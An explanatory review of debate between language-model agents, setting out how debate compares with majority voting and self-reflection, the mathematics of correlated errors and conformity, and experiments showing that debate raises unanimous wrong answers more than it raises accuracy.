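# Error amplification in debates between language models, and the safeguards against it

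## How language models debate, and what it means for a debate to amplify error

In multi-agent debate, several large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, discuss a question before giving a single answer. Each running copy of a model is called an agent. The agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and answer again, usually for a few rounds. Researchers have tried the method on school mathematics, exam questions, computer code, investment advice and grading other models' work.

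Debate between language models rests on the hope that, like people, they will catch mistakes by checking each other's work. A model that has made a calculation error may correct it after seeing another agent's working. But an agent with the right answer can also abandon it because two others give a wrong one. The agents often run on the same trained model, so they share its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Whether debate corrects errors or multiplies them depends partly on the models but also, more than one might expect, on what debate is compared with and what is measured.

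### One question, three agents

In an invented question, a shop raises a price by 20 percent and later cuts the new price by 20 percent. Compared with the original, the final price is (A) the same, (B) 4 percent lower, (C) 4 percent higher or (D) 20 percent lower. The right answer is B, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Someone who assumes the two percentages cancel out would choose A. Current models would rarely make this mistake, but harder questions contain similar traps.

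In round 0, three agents running on the same model receive the question separately. Their answers can differ because a model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Agent 1 assumes the percentages cancel and answers A. Agent 2 multiplies and answers B. Agent 3 also answers A.

The software that runs the debate then pastes the answers of Agents 2 and 3, with their reasoning, into a new prompt for Agent 1, and does the same for the other two. The standard wording comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), who told each agent in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* to treat the others' opinions "as additional advice" and give an updated answer.

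In round 1 every agent answers again. Suppose Agent 2 switches to A because it is outnumbered, while Agents 1 and 3 take each other's agreement as confirmation and keep A. All three now answer A. If Agent 2 instead keeps B and Agents 1 and 3 follow the multiplication, all three answer B. Because the agents revise at the same time, they can also swap sides. If Agents 1 and 3 move to B while Agent 2 moves to A, the disagreement continues into another round with the majority reversed.

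Some systems end the debate after a fixed number of rounds, some stop as soon as all the agents agree, and some let a further model decide when to stop. The final answer then comes from that model or from a vote over the last round. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, use the simplest version. The agents first answer independently, then revise their answers over two rounds in which each agent sees its own last answer and everyone else's. A majority vote then determines the final answer.

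### The same question without a debate

A single judge is one model answering once. If the three answers above are typical of the model, it picks A two times in three.

A majority vote picks the most common of the three independent answers without any debate, so A wins two to one. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the answers come from one model.

The reflection control is less obvious but more useful. Each agent is prompted to reconsider its own previous answer, for the same number of rounds as the debate, but never sees another agent's answer. Suppose Agent 1 redoes the sum, finds the mistake and switches to B, while the others keep their answers.

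| Procedure | Last answers | Verdict | Unanimous | Answers written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge (typical case) | A | wrong | – | 1 |
| Majority vote | A, B, A | wrong | no | 3 |
| Reflection control, one round | B, B, A | right | no | 6 |
| Debate, one round | A, A, A | wrong | yes | 6 |

The debate's verdict was no worse than the vote's, which was already wrong. But the group lost a right answer that it would have had under the reflection control. The debate also removed the only dissent, which might have prompted someone to check the answer again.

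The control matters because asking a model to reconsider can by itself change its answer. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found that asking a panel of seven models to reconsider without seeing their peers' answers produced about four fifths of the increase in agreement that a round of debate did. Without that comparison, the whole increase would have looked like the influence of other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, add a further control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. This separates the effect of what the peers say from the effect of a longer prompt, though imperfectly, because reasoning about another problem can still contain useful arithmetic.

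### Debating to win and debating to agree

Debate between AI systems began as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice proposes a holiday in Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than survey every consideration about holidays.

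The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as something to test in each setting. They also proved that, in an idealised debate between perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which is roughly everything a computer can work out with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be much smaller. The debate was meant for training, and the finished system could answer without debating. Tests with people had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that in early work some arguments were so long and tangled that the honest debater had no concise rebuttal, but that later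 studies found debate made judges more accurate.

Du and colleagues used the word "debate" for a different procedure. Their agents have no assigned sides and no judge to persuade. The agents revise their answers towards a shared one, and the aim is accuracy on ordinary questions. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable" and got better results from prompts that made them more stubborn. They also reported as a limitation that debates usually converged but that the shared answers were "not necessarily correct".

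In the same month, Liang and colleagues (2023) brought back the opposing sides and added a model as judge in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They worried that a model that has settled on an answer seldom finds a new one by reflecting alone. In their design, an affirmative side argues, a negative side must disagree, and the judge decides after each round whether the debate has reached the solution. If the rounds run out first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole record.

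These designs are either competitive or consensus-seeking. In competitive debate, the agents hold opposite answers and try to convince a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, they revise their answers towards agreement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, define both by what an agent stands to gain. A competitive debater's payoff is the probability that the judge's verdict matches its own position, while consensus-seeking debaters share a payoff, the probability that they end up agreeing. Neither formula includes whether the answer is correct. The typical failures of competitive debate are invented evidence and overconfident claims, while that of consensus-seeking debate is the loss of useful disagreement. On the shop question, a competitive debate would assign A to one agent and B to another, and an error would mean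 that the agent with the wrong answer persuaded the judge, without either agent needing to change sides. Some systems combine the two kinds. Chen and colleagues list the design with an affirmative and a negative side under both headings, which is reasonable because its debaters must oppose each other while their instructions name the correct answer as the common objective.

### Judges, moderators and meta-judges

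Researchers use the titles "judge" and "moderator" loosely. In the design by Liang and colleagues, the prompt for the judge even includes the words "You are a moderator". It is more useful to distinguish roles by whether they decide the answer or run the discussion.

A judge only gives a verdict, whether on two debaters' arguments or on two essays that other models wrote, while a moderator also controls the process. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates a debate layer, which produces the arguments, from a decision layer, which turns them into one answer. In the decision layer, a moderator monitors whether the discussion is still making progress, continues or stops it, and gives the final answer. The decision layer can also be a majority vote after a fixed number of rounds, which needs no model.

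A meta-judge reads several finished, independent verdicts, so it has no discussion to steer. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions, one that selects the best verdict and one that writes its own. If the verdicts on the shop question were A, B and A, with the reasoning attached, a meta-judge could choose B against the majority, as a moderator could, whereas a vote would choose A. But the result then depends on one model. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that a judge supplies a clear rule for ending a debate but exposes the result to any bias the judge has.

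Judges can also debate each other. In the version that Ma and colleagues study, one model compares two responses, a critic challenges its verdict, and the first model then makes the final decision.

### What to count

Accuracy, the share of questions with a right final answer, is the usual measure. It is also the one that hides most.

One thing it hides is movement. Agents flip from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct, and the two can nearly cancel. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports just this, a slight average edge over voting made up of many wins and many losses. Bertalanič and Fortuna give each direction a rate. The vulnerability rate is the probability that an agent is wrong after a round, given that it was right before. The recovery rate is the probability that it is right afterwards, given that it was wrong. If a share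 *a* of answers was right before the round, the share afterwards is

*a* × (1 − vulnerability) + (1 − *a*) × recovery.

The two rates are easy to misread because they apply to groups of different sizes. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, the vulnerability rate is 10 percent and the recovery rate is 30 percent. After a round of debate, 8 right answers have become wrong and 6 wrong answers have become right, so accuracy falls to 78 percent even though the recovery rate is three times the vulnerability rate. The group's vote can also discard a right answer that some agent still holds. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the share of questions lost this way the oracle gap, and they found teams that did worse than their self-correcting controls even though their members' recovery rate was higher than their vulnerability rate.

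The rate of wrong consensus is the share of questions on which all agents give the same incorrect answer. It can rise even when accuracy rises. Imagine 100 questions on which the first vote gets 80 right and 20 wrong, with the agents unanimous on 8 of the wrong ones. After debate the group gets 81 right and 19 wrong, but is now unanimous on 17 of the wrong ones. Accuracy has improved slightly, but anyone who takes agreement as a sign that an answer is safe is much worse off, because the agents disagreed on 12 of the errors before the debate and on only 2 after it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in three models. Accuracy was roughly level with the first vote or slightly above it, while wrong consensus was clearly above the reflection control. They argue that accuracy should always come with a measure of dependence, such as the number of effective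 independent voters, which is how many truly independent voters would correct errors as well as the group does.

Judges' verdicts often have no agreed right answer, so researchers measure consistency instead. Ma and colleagues collect verdicts before and after changing something that should not matter, then report the share that stayed the same. They swap the order of the two responses, pad one of them with extra words, or add a line saying that most people prefer one of them. They also test asking the judge to reason through the task first, but this change can matter, and a different verdict could be an improvement. Consistency also doesn't measure correctness, since a judge that always prefers the worse essay scores perfectly. For a similar reason, Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measures bias and performance separately, recording both the share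 of money in American companies and the return for debates about stock portfolios.

### Matching the computing

When three agents answer independently and then debate for three rounds, they produce twelve answers, while a single judge produces one. If the debate does better, the reason may be the eleven extra attempts rather than the discussion. The early evidence has this weakness, since the tests by Du and colleagues compared debating agents that answered repeatedly with a majority vote among several agents that each answered once.

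*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compares debate with voting using the same number of answers. Three agents answer three times each, first independently and then in debate, and the result is compared with a vote over nine separate answers from the same model. Debate beat a single agent on most tasks but tied with or lost to the nine-answer vote. Matching the number of answers still favours debate, because its agents also read each other's answers. Both methods wrote about the same amount, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for) in total.

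Reading can also crowd out thinking. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, consider agents with a fixed limit on the text they may read and write together. If the limit is *W* tokens, the question takes *q*, each peer's message *m* and fixed overhead *c*, then an agent in a group of *n* has

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

tokens left for its own reasoning. With a limit of 2,000, a question of 200, overhead of 50 and messages of 400, an agent working alone has 1,750 tokens. In a group of three it has 950, and in a group of five only 150, perhaps too few to finish the calculation. Under such limits Nguyen and colleagues found that independent answers plus a vote matched or beat debate in 93 percent of the settings they tried. The gap nearly vanished when the limit was generous, so this handicap should weigh little on models with plenty of room. The bill for the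 extra reading remains.

No single comparison suits every purpose. A vote that costs as much as the debate tests whether the money would be better spent on voting. The reflection control keeps the number of answers and rounds the same as in the debate, which isolates the effect of reading peers' answers.

### More often wrong than what?

A debate amplifies error when the group is wrong, or unanimously wrong, more often after debating than a stated baseline is on the same questions. Using the same questions matters because dropping cases can skew the comparison. Shu had to drop cases in which a model's reply was unreadable, and those were mostly contested cases. Comparing all the cases before debate with only the remaining cases afterwards would have overstated the loss of disagreement by about 13 percentage points.

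Whether a debate amplifies error can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an error amplification factor as the error rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, so anything above 1 means added error. Suppose a single judge is wrong on 30 percent of questions, a debate on 25 percent, and a vote over the same number of answers on 20 percent. The debate suppresses error compared with the single judge, with a factor of 0.83, but amplifies it compared with the vote, where the same ratio is 1.25. The debate gained from starting with several answers, then lost part of that gain in discussion.

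A claim that debate amplifies error therefore has to specify the baseline and the measure. Someone choosing between a debate and a single judge needs to know whether the debate gives more wrong answers. Someone who already has the budget for a debate needs to compare it with a majority vote that uses the same budget. The reflection control tests whether agents mislead one another. Whether their agreement deserves trust depends on the rate of wrong consensus, which can rise even when the debate is more accurate in every comparison.

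## The mathematics of shared errors and copied answers

Simple voting arithmetic shows what happens when agents share mistakes. Three mathematical models deal with the mistakes that agents copy from each other, and at first these models seem to contradict one another.

### Voting on a shared mistake

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right when every voter chooses between two answers and is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time at *p* = 0.6 (0.216 + 0.432) and 35.2 percent of the time at *p* = 0.4 (0.064 + 0.288).

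As voters are added, the majority's accuracy climbs towards 100 percent if each voter is right more than half the time, and falls towards zero if each is right less than half the time. In the second case, the best jury is a single voter. A language model is right less than half the time on questions with a trap that usually catches it. If the model in the shop question picks the wrong answer A two times in three and the right answer B otherwise, a single judge is right 33 percent of the time. A majority vote of three is right only 26 percent of the time, even before any debate takes place.

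With more than two options, voting can improve accuracy even when each agent is right less than half the time, provided the agents' errors are spread over different wrong answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that with enough voters the most common answer is almost surely right, as long as each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any single wrong one. A model that picks the right option 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong ones 20 percent of the time meets that condition. In this case the guarantee requires more than 100 voters, so it doesn't cover a group of three. A vote can overcome ignorance, which spreads errors over several answers, but not a misconception that concentrates them on one wrong answer and makes it the most common.

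### How many voters three agents are worth

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half. A single agent using this model scores 60 percent overall. A majority vote of three such agents scores 97.2 percent on the first half but 21.6 percent on the second. The vote's average is 59.4 percent, slightly worse than one agent, while Condorcet's formula with *p* = 0.6 gives 64.8 percent.

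The formula fails here because the agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. Their answers to any one question are separate random draws, but across the whole set, an error by one agent suggests that the question is hard and that the others are more likely to be wrong too. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 for independent voters, 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together, and 0.375 in this example.

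From ρ one can work out how many independent voters a group is worth. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let *v* be the variance of one voter's score, a measure of how much it varies. The variance of the total of *N* scores adds up *N* terms of *v*, one per voter, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρ*v*, one for each voter paired with each other voter. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the group's average score:

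*v* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

For *M* independent voters it would be *v*/*M*. The two are equal when

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

which for three agents is 3/(1 + 2ρ). Three agents are therefore worth 3 voters at ρ = 0, 1.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 1. The agents in the example are worth about 1.7. Adding more of them helps little, because *M* can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand agents are worth fewer than two voters.

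*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression in an upper limit on how often a vote is wrong, taking ρ as the highest correlation between any two agents on any answer. The formula is a shortcut that matches the spread of the votes. Strictly speaking, the number of effective independent voters depends on how many errors the group corrects, which can differ between two groups with the same ρ.

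A simple model of copying shows how correlation affects the verdicts. With probability ρ, all three agents give the same randomly drawn answer, and otherwise they answer independently.

| ρ | Effective voters | Vote right if each agent is right 60% of the time | Vote right if each agent is right 40% of the time | All three wrong (agents at 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
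| 0.5 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 23.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Correlation of this kind moves the vote's accuracy back towards that of a single judge, slightly lowering it for good agents and slightly raising it for bad ones. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong changes far more. For the agents with 60 percent accuracy, it rises from 23 percent at ρ = 0 to 36 percent at ρ = 0.5.

### Copies that count as fresh evidence

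In a debate the agents also read the votes. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model this with what they call latent concepts, the ideas behind an answer. An agent infers from the question and its peers' messages which concept is probably at work, then answers accordingly. They assume that once the concept is fixed, the question and the messages have no further influence on the answer. The probability of an agent's next answer is then proportional to a sum over all concepts θ of

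P(answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × P(message 1 | θ) × … × P(message *n* | θ),

where every probability is the agent's own estimate. Without the message terms, this is how the agent would have answered alone.

The shop question involves two concepts, "multiply the factors", which is right, and "the percentages cancel", which is wrong. Suppose an agent that has seen only the question puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of multiplying, and considers the answer A three times as likely to come from someone who thinks the percentages cancel as from someone who multiplies. After one message with the answer A, the odds in favour of multiplying fall to 2 to 3. A second such message makes them 2 to 9 and a third 2 to 27, at which point the agent gives the wrong method a probability of 93 percent.

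The multiplication is reasonable if the three messages are separate pieces of evidence, but the formula doesn't correct for shared errors. If the messages come from three copies of one model that made the same mistake, they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the odds should have stayed near 2 to 3.

Estornell and Liu show that if all the agents are identical, the chance that a round changes the concept they find most likely goes to zero as the group grows. They also show that as more messages point to the same concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next answer, regardless of the question and the other messages. This happens because each copy of a message lowers the relative weight of a worse-fitting concept by the same factor, so even a slight difference in fit compounds.

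Their third result concerns misconceptions. They define a model as having a misconception if it treats a wrong concept as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true concept generates. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. They argue that adding other models is unlikely to help, because models are trained on much the same data.

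The first two theorems describe what happens as groups become very large, so for three or five agents they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. To test whether models follow the majority in practice, Estornell and Liu prompted models to produce eleven responses, controlling how many gave a randomly picked answer, and showed all eleven to a model. The model repeated that answer more often when more of the responses gave it. Showing the model only the five most varied responses weakened the effect.

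Ordinary debates on their benchmarks did better than this might suggest. Six copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for ten rounds answered 84 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, against 80 percent for one copy alone. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 53 to 88 percent. Mistral, however, fell from 66 to 65 percent on exam questions. Calculation errors tend to differ from copy to copy, so a group can outvote them, which could explain the arithmetic gain. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote without debate, so it can't show how much the discussion added.

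Estornell and Liu also tried three repairs together: keeping the most varied responses, keeping those most relevant to the question, and having a model find and correct misconceptions in each response. The combination raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on exam questions from 74 to 79 percent and usually matched or beat plain debate elsewhere. Some of the repairs made results worse when used alone. Choosing varied responses relies on software that measures how similar two texts are, so it works poorly on arithmetic, where almost all workings look alike.

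### Why the average belief can stand still

Choi and colleagues reach a milder conclusion with a different model. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. To reply, it first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to turn counts into uncertain probabilities. It then draws an answer using those probabilities, so its overall chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the counts. When the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's count.

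Take an agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It now reads one answer from an identical peer. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, the counts become 4 and 2, and the belief rises to 0.667. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, the counts become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 0.5. The expected belief is

0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6,

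exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. Individual debates move up or down, but no number of further rounds improves the average, and none makes it worse.

The proof requires that the peers an agent reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself. This holds if identical agents all read one another, but it can fail if they read different peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle one reads both ends but the ends do not read each other. If only one end starts with the right answer, the three agents' beliefs differ after one round, and the middle agent's expected belief can then change. With agents of different ability, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone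 and all agents hold the same total number of counts. An agent with more counts is harder to move, so average accuracy can rise if the agents that are right also hold more counts. Debates weighted by confidence try to use this effect.

The update rests on a stronger assumption, that every answer adds one count whether it is right or wrong and however good the reasoning behind it. The model therefore leaves out the influence of better reasoning, which is supposed to make debate work.

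Debate can still do harm when average accuracy stays the same, because it can correlate the agents' errors. Suppose three identical agents, each with counts of 3 and 2, read all three answers, including their own, and answer again. Each is still right exactly 60 percent of the time, but reading the same answers has moved them in the same direction, so their errors are now correlated, with ρ at about 0.05. The accuracy of a majority vote drops from 64.8 to 64.2 percent, and wrong consensus rises from 6.4 to 7.8 percent. Agents that start with fewer counts copy more. If the agents have the same belief of 0.6 but a total of only one count each, ρ reaches 0.19 after a single round, and the three agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent voters.

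Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks and found that voting did about as well as debate, or better, in most comparisons. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9 percent, the best form of debate 73.8 percent and a single agent 72.1 percent. The ranking was the same with Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that some earlier results favoring debate may have come from software that misread the agents' final answers. On school mathematics, debate led voting by 75 to 67 percent under an older extraction method, but voting led by 94 to 89 percent when every agent had to state its answer in a fixed format.

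The evidence for the martingale is mixed. Between rounds 1 and 5, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost level on most benchmarks, but the Qwen agents fell from 49 to 40 percent on formal logic. Their arithmetic results are even harder to explain. A single Qwen agent got 81 percent of the questions right, while the debating agents averaged 54 percent in round 1. If round 1 means the first exchange of answers, as the notation implies, most of the loss in accuracy happened before the first point on the graph. Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct test, repeating the next round five times from the same starting point. The results were close to the theory, with average accuracy on formal logic moving by between half a percentage point and about two percentage points.

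Because a neutral process doesn't improve accuracy on average, the researchers tried biasing debate toward correct answers. They first used the answer key to prevent agents from changing an answer once it was correct. After five rounds of debate, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 71 to 83 percent. The answer key isn't available in practice, so they used the majority answer as a stand-in. They either told agents to keep an answer that matched the majority or had them adopt the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both rules beat ordinary debate on average, but neither quite matched the average for voting without debate.

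### Adding a push towards the truth

Liu and colleagues put the missing reasoning back into the model. Besides one count per peer answer, an agent adds counts for its own judgement of the arguments it has read, which they call private critique. What matters is the critique advantage δ, the extra weight that the critique gives the right answer beyond what the agent's present belief would have given it. Under the same conditions as before, the expected belief then changes in each round by

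δ / (old counts + new counts).

In the same example, the agent with counts of 3 and 2 now adds one count for its peer's answer and one for its own critique. If the critique picks the right answer 80 percent of the time, δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.2/7, or about 0.63. If the critique picks it only 40 percent of the time, the expected belief falls to about 0.57, so thinking about the arguments helps only if the agent judges them more accurately than it first answered.

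The gains also shrink from round to round, because each new count is added to a larger total and changes it less. Meanwhile, the agents read more of the same material, so ρ rises and voting corrects fewer errors. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy in debates often peaks early and then declines.

They then trained models to have a positive δ. During training, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem. The software picks two of them (in one version, the two most common answers) and prompts the model to compare them and answer again. The model earns a reward for a right answer both times. The comparison model went through the same kind of training without the debates.

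In tests with five agents and one round, the debate-trained version of Qwen3-8B gained 4.9 points on average over its own majority vote, while the comparison model lost 0.6 points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the debate-trained version gained 3.5 points and the comparison model gained 0.1. Training raised the smaller model's switches from wrong to right from 5.3 to 9.4 percent of answers and reduced its switches from right to wrong from 3.3 to 2.2 percent. This is good evidence that the martingale describes agents with nothing useful to add to a majority vote, rather than debate in general. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer and assign the reward. On four benchmarks outside mathematics, the trained 4B models gained at most half a point on average from debating.

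Agents using the trained model could still copy wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, the 4B version scored 1.1 points lower with debate than with a vote over its own answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, five agents had to simplify (−*k* + 4) + (−2 + 3*k*), which is 2*k* + 2. One response went on to find the coefficient of *k*, which the problem had not asked for, and gave 2 as its answer. Over the next two rounds, more agents made the same mistake. At the start, wrong responses on that set were on average three times as long as right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their length let them dominate what the agents read. The counting model gives long and short answers the same weight.

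### When a slight lean becomes a consensus

Okawa borrows an equation from the physics of magnets, in which many small parts tend to line up with their neighbours. Score one of two possible answers as +1 and the other as −1, and let *m*(*t*) be the group's average in round *t*. An even split gives *m* = 0, and unanimity gives +1 or −1. The average in the next round is

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[β(*Jm*(*t*) + *h*)].

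Here *J* is the strength of conformity and *h* is each agent's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, steepest at zero and flattening towards −1 and +1. The factor β is high when agents nearly always give the answer they favour and low when their answers are largely random. Okawa sets it to 1 divided by the sampling temperature.

With *J* = 1, a slight lean of *h* = 0.05 and β = 2, a group that starts evenly split has *m* values of 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95 in the first five rounds. It levels off near 0.97, where about 98 percent of the answers are the same. With β = 0.5, *m* rises only to about 0.05, a split of 52.5 to 47.5.

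Close to an even split, tanh is almost a straight line, so each round multiplies the existing imbalance by about β*J*. The imbalance grows until the curve flattens out if β*J* is above 1, but fades if β*J* is below 1, leaving only a modest effect of the agents' own lean.

Above the line, the early answers also matter a great deal. At β = 2 there is a second resting point, near −0.95. If four of ten agents start with the option they all slightly favour and six start against it, *m* begins at −0.2 and falls to this second point. The group can then agree almost unanimously on an answer that each member, asked alone, would have been slightly less likely to give.

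The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In groups of three to ten, chance makes the change gradual. In the version for debates, the pull also grows with the number of peers each agent reads, so Okawa expects less lock-in when agents read fewer answers, conform less or run at a higher temperature.

In the controlled tests, agents chose between the symbols O and I, or assigned a task to Jane or John. Neither choice has a right answer, so any strong consensus reflects bias. Okawa could also adjust the bias directly by making one option more likely in the model's output. Even a weak bias grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds at low temperatures, but not at high ones.

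Two more realistic tests showed the same pattern over seven rounds. In one, ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano advised someone with $10,000 to invest. In the other, six judges, either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, compared 148 pairs of answers that those two models had written. At a temperature of 0.1, the advisers converged on American shares and the GPT-3.5 judges on the answers that GPT-3.5 had written, usually within one or two rounds. The debate strengthened a bias that was there at the start. At temperatures of 0.8 and 1.4, the groups resisted this much better.

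Mixing agents helped somewhat. Three copies of one model reached final values of *m* between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the lean, while a group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. In the equation, averaging different S-curves produces a gentler one. Okawa then tried agents on the same model at different temperatures. The advisers' bias score fell from 0.918 at a uniform temperature of 1.5 to 0.898 with mixed temperatures, and the judges' fell from 0.895 to 0.876. Both groups also performed slightly better, but these differences are about as large as the measurement uncertainty, and the bias remained high.

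Okawa's conformity estimates for the GPT models fit the theory poorly. The values estimated from the debates were negative, as if these models moved away from the group. In the equation, a negative *J* cannot turn a small lean into a consensus, yet GPT-4.1 Nano was among the models that locked in at low temperatures. The equation may capture the overall pattern without describing how each model responds to its peers.

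### How steeply agents follow the majority

Copying does no harm on average in the model of Choi and colleagues, but in the other two models it can turn a minor bias or a shared misconception into the group's answer. The models disagree because they differ in one assumption, which is how much more likely an agent becomes to give an answer as more of its peers give it. The table shows this for an agent that has no preference of its own and reads ten peers. The figures for Estornell and Liu's model are based on the assumption that each message doubles the odds of the answer it contains.

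| Model | Chance of joining six of ten peers | Chance of joining eight of ten peers |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 60% | 80% |
| Okawa, β = 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
| Okawa, β = 2 | 69% | 92% |
| Estornell and Liu | 80% | 98% |

If agents choose each answer with a probability equal to its share among their peers, the group's split changes only by chance, which makes it a martingale. If they join a majority of six out of ten with more than 60 percent probability, they enlarge it, and the next round starts from a bigger majority. Okawa's model and Estornell and Liu's are more similar than they look, because with two options Okawa's equation also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for every peer answer, about 1.5 in the table's row for β = 2.

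The experiments do not settle which curve is right, partly because they measured different things. In Okawa's controlled tests, agents saw only one another's choices, on questions where no argument could prove an answer wrong. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, agents exchanged full responses on questions with right answers, and the main result was an average over many questions.

Such an average can hide amplification. The model in the earlier example is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent on the other half. If every agent adopts the majority answer of a group of three, accuracy rises to 97.2 percent on the easy half and falls to 21.6 percent on the hard half. The average moves only from 60 to 59.4 percent. On a graph of average accuracy, the debate would look like a martingale, although it has made shared errors more common on the hard half.

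Distinguishing a martingale from amplification requires splitting the questions into two groups by how often the agents were right before the debate. In a martingale, neither group's accuracy changes on average, while under amplification the two accuracies move apart. The benchmarks of Choi and colleagues allow only a rough version of this test, and the results are mixed. Between rounds 1 and 5, the Qwen agents' accuracy fell on formal logic, where it started at 49 percent, and rose slightly on commonsense questions, where it started at 82 percent, as amplification would predict. But it also fell on school mathematics, from 77 to 73 percent, which fits neither account.

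In all the models, agents that read the same answers become less independent. Proportional copying is therefore enough to produce the pattern that Batra and colleagues found, more consensus on wrong answers with about the same accuracy, and a steeper curve would make it worse.

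## What happens when agents read one another's answers

The mathematical models disagree about how closely agents follow one another, so the question needs to be tested by experiment. Batra and colleagues gave three copies of one model 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. The agents answered separately and then debated for three rounds. In a control condition, they reflected for three rounds instead of debating. The researchers ran the experiment with each of three small, openly available models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

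### More agreement than accuracy

Debate made the majority answer slightly more accurate than the first vote, by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen (from 88.0 to 89.2 percent), 1.2 for Gemma and 0.5 for Llama, though Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Debate had a larger effect on wrong consensus, which was 3.1 points higher than with reflection for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Llama's debating agents were unanimously wrong on 19.2 percent of the questions.

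These figures leave out questions on which at least one agent gave no readable answer. Such failures are most common in round 0, so counting them as errors would have inflated the gain from debate to about three points.

Llama's small average gain also combines a rise in accuracy on safety questions, from 73.9 to 78.1 percent, with a fall on knowledge questions, from 75.7 to 71.6 percent. The rate of wrong consensus on the knowledge questions was 22.9 percent after debate and 11.0 percent after reflection.

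Most of the new agreement came from a lone dissenter switching to the majority's answer. When the first answers split two to one and the debate ended unanimously, the group settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimous on the same wrong answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 54 and 43 percent, respectively, after reflection.

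Batra and colleagues ran the debates for twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. By the end, on questions that had initially divided the agents, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. Debate also increased agreement on questions with no correct answer. In the three-round runs with Qwen, it raised the share of unanimous answers by 37 percentage points on moral dilemmas with defensible answers on both sides, and by 34 points on public policy questions.

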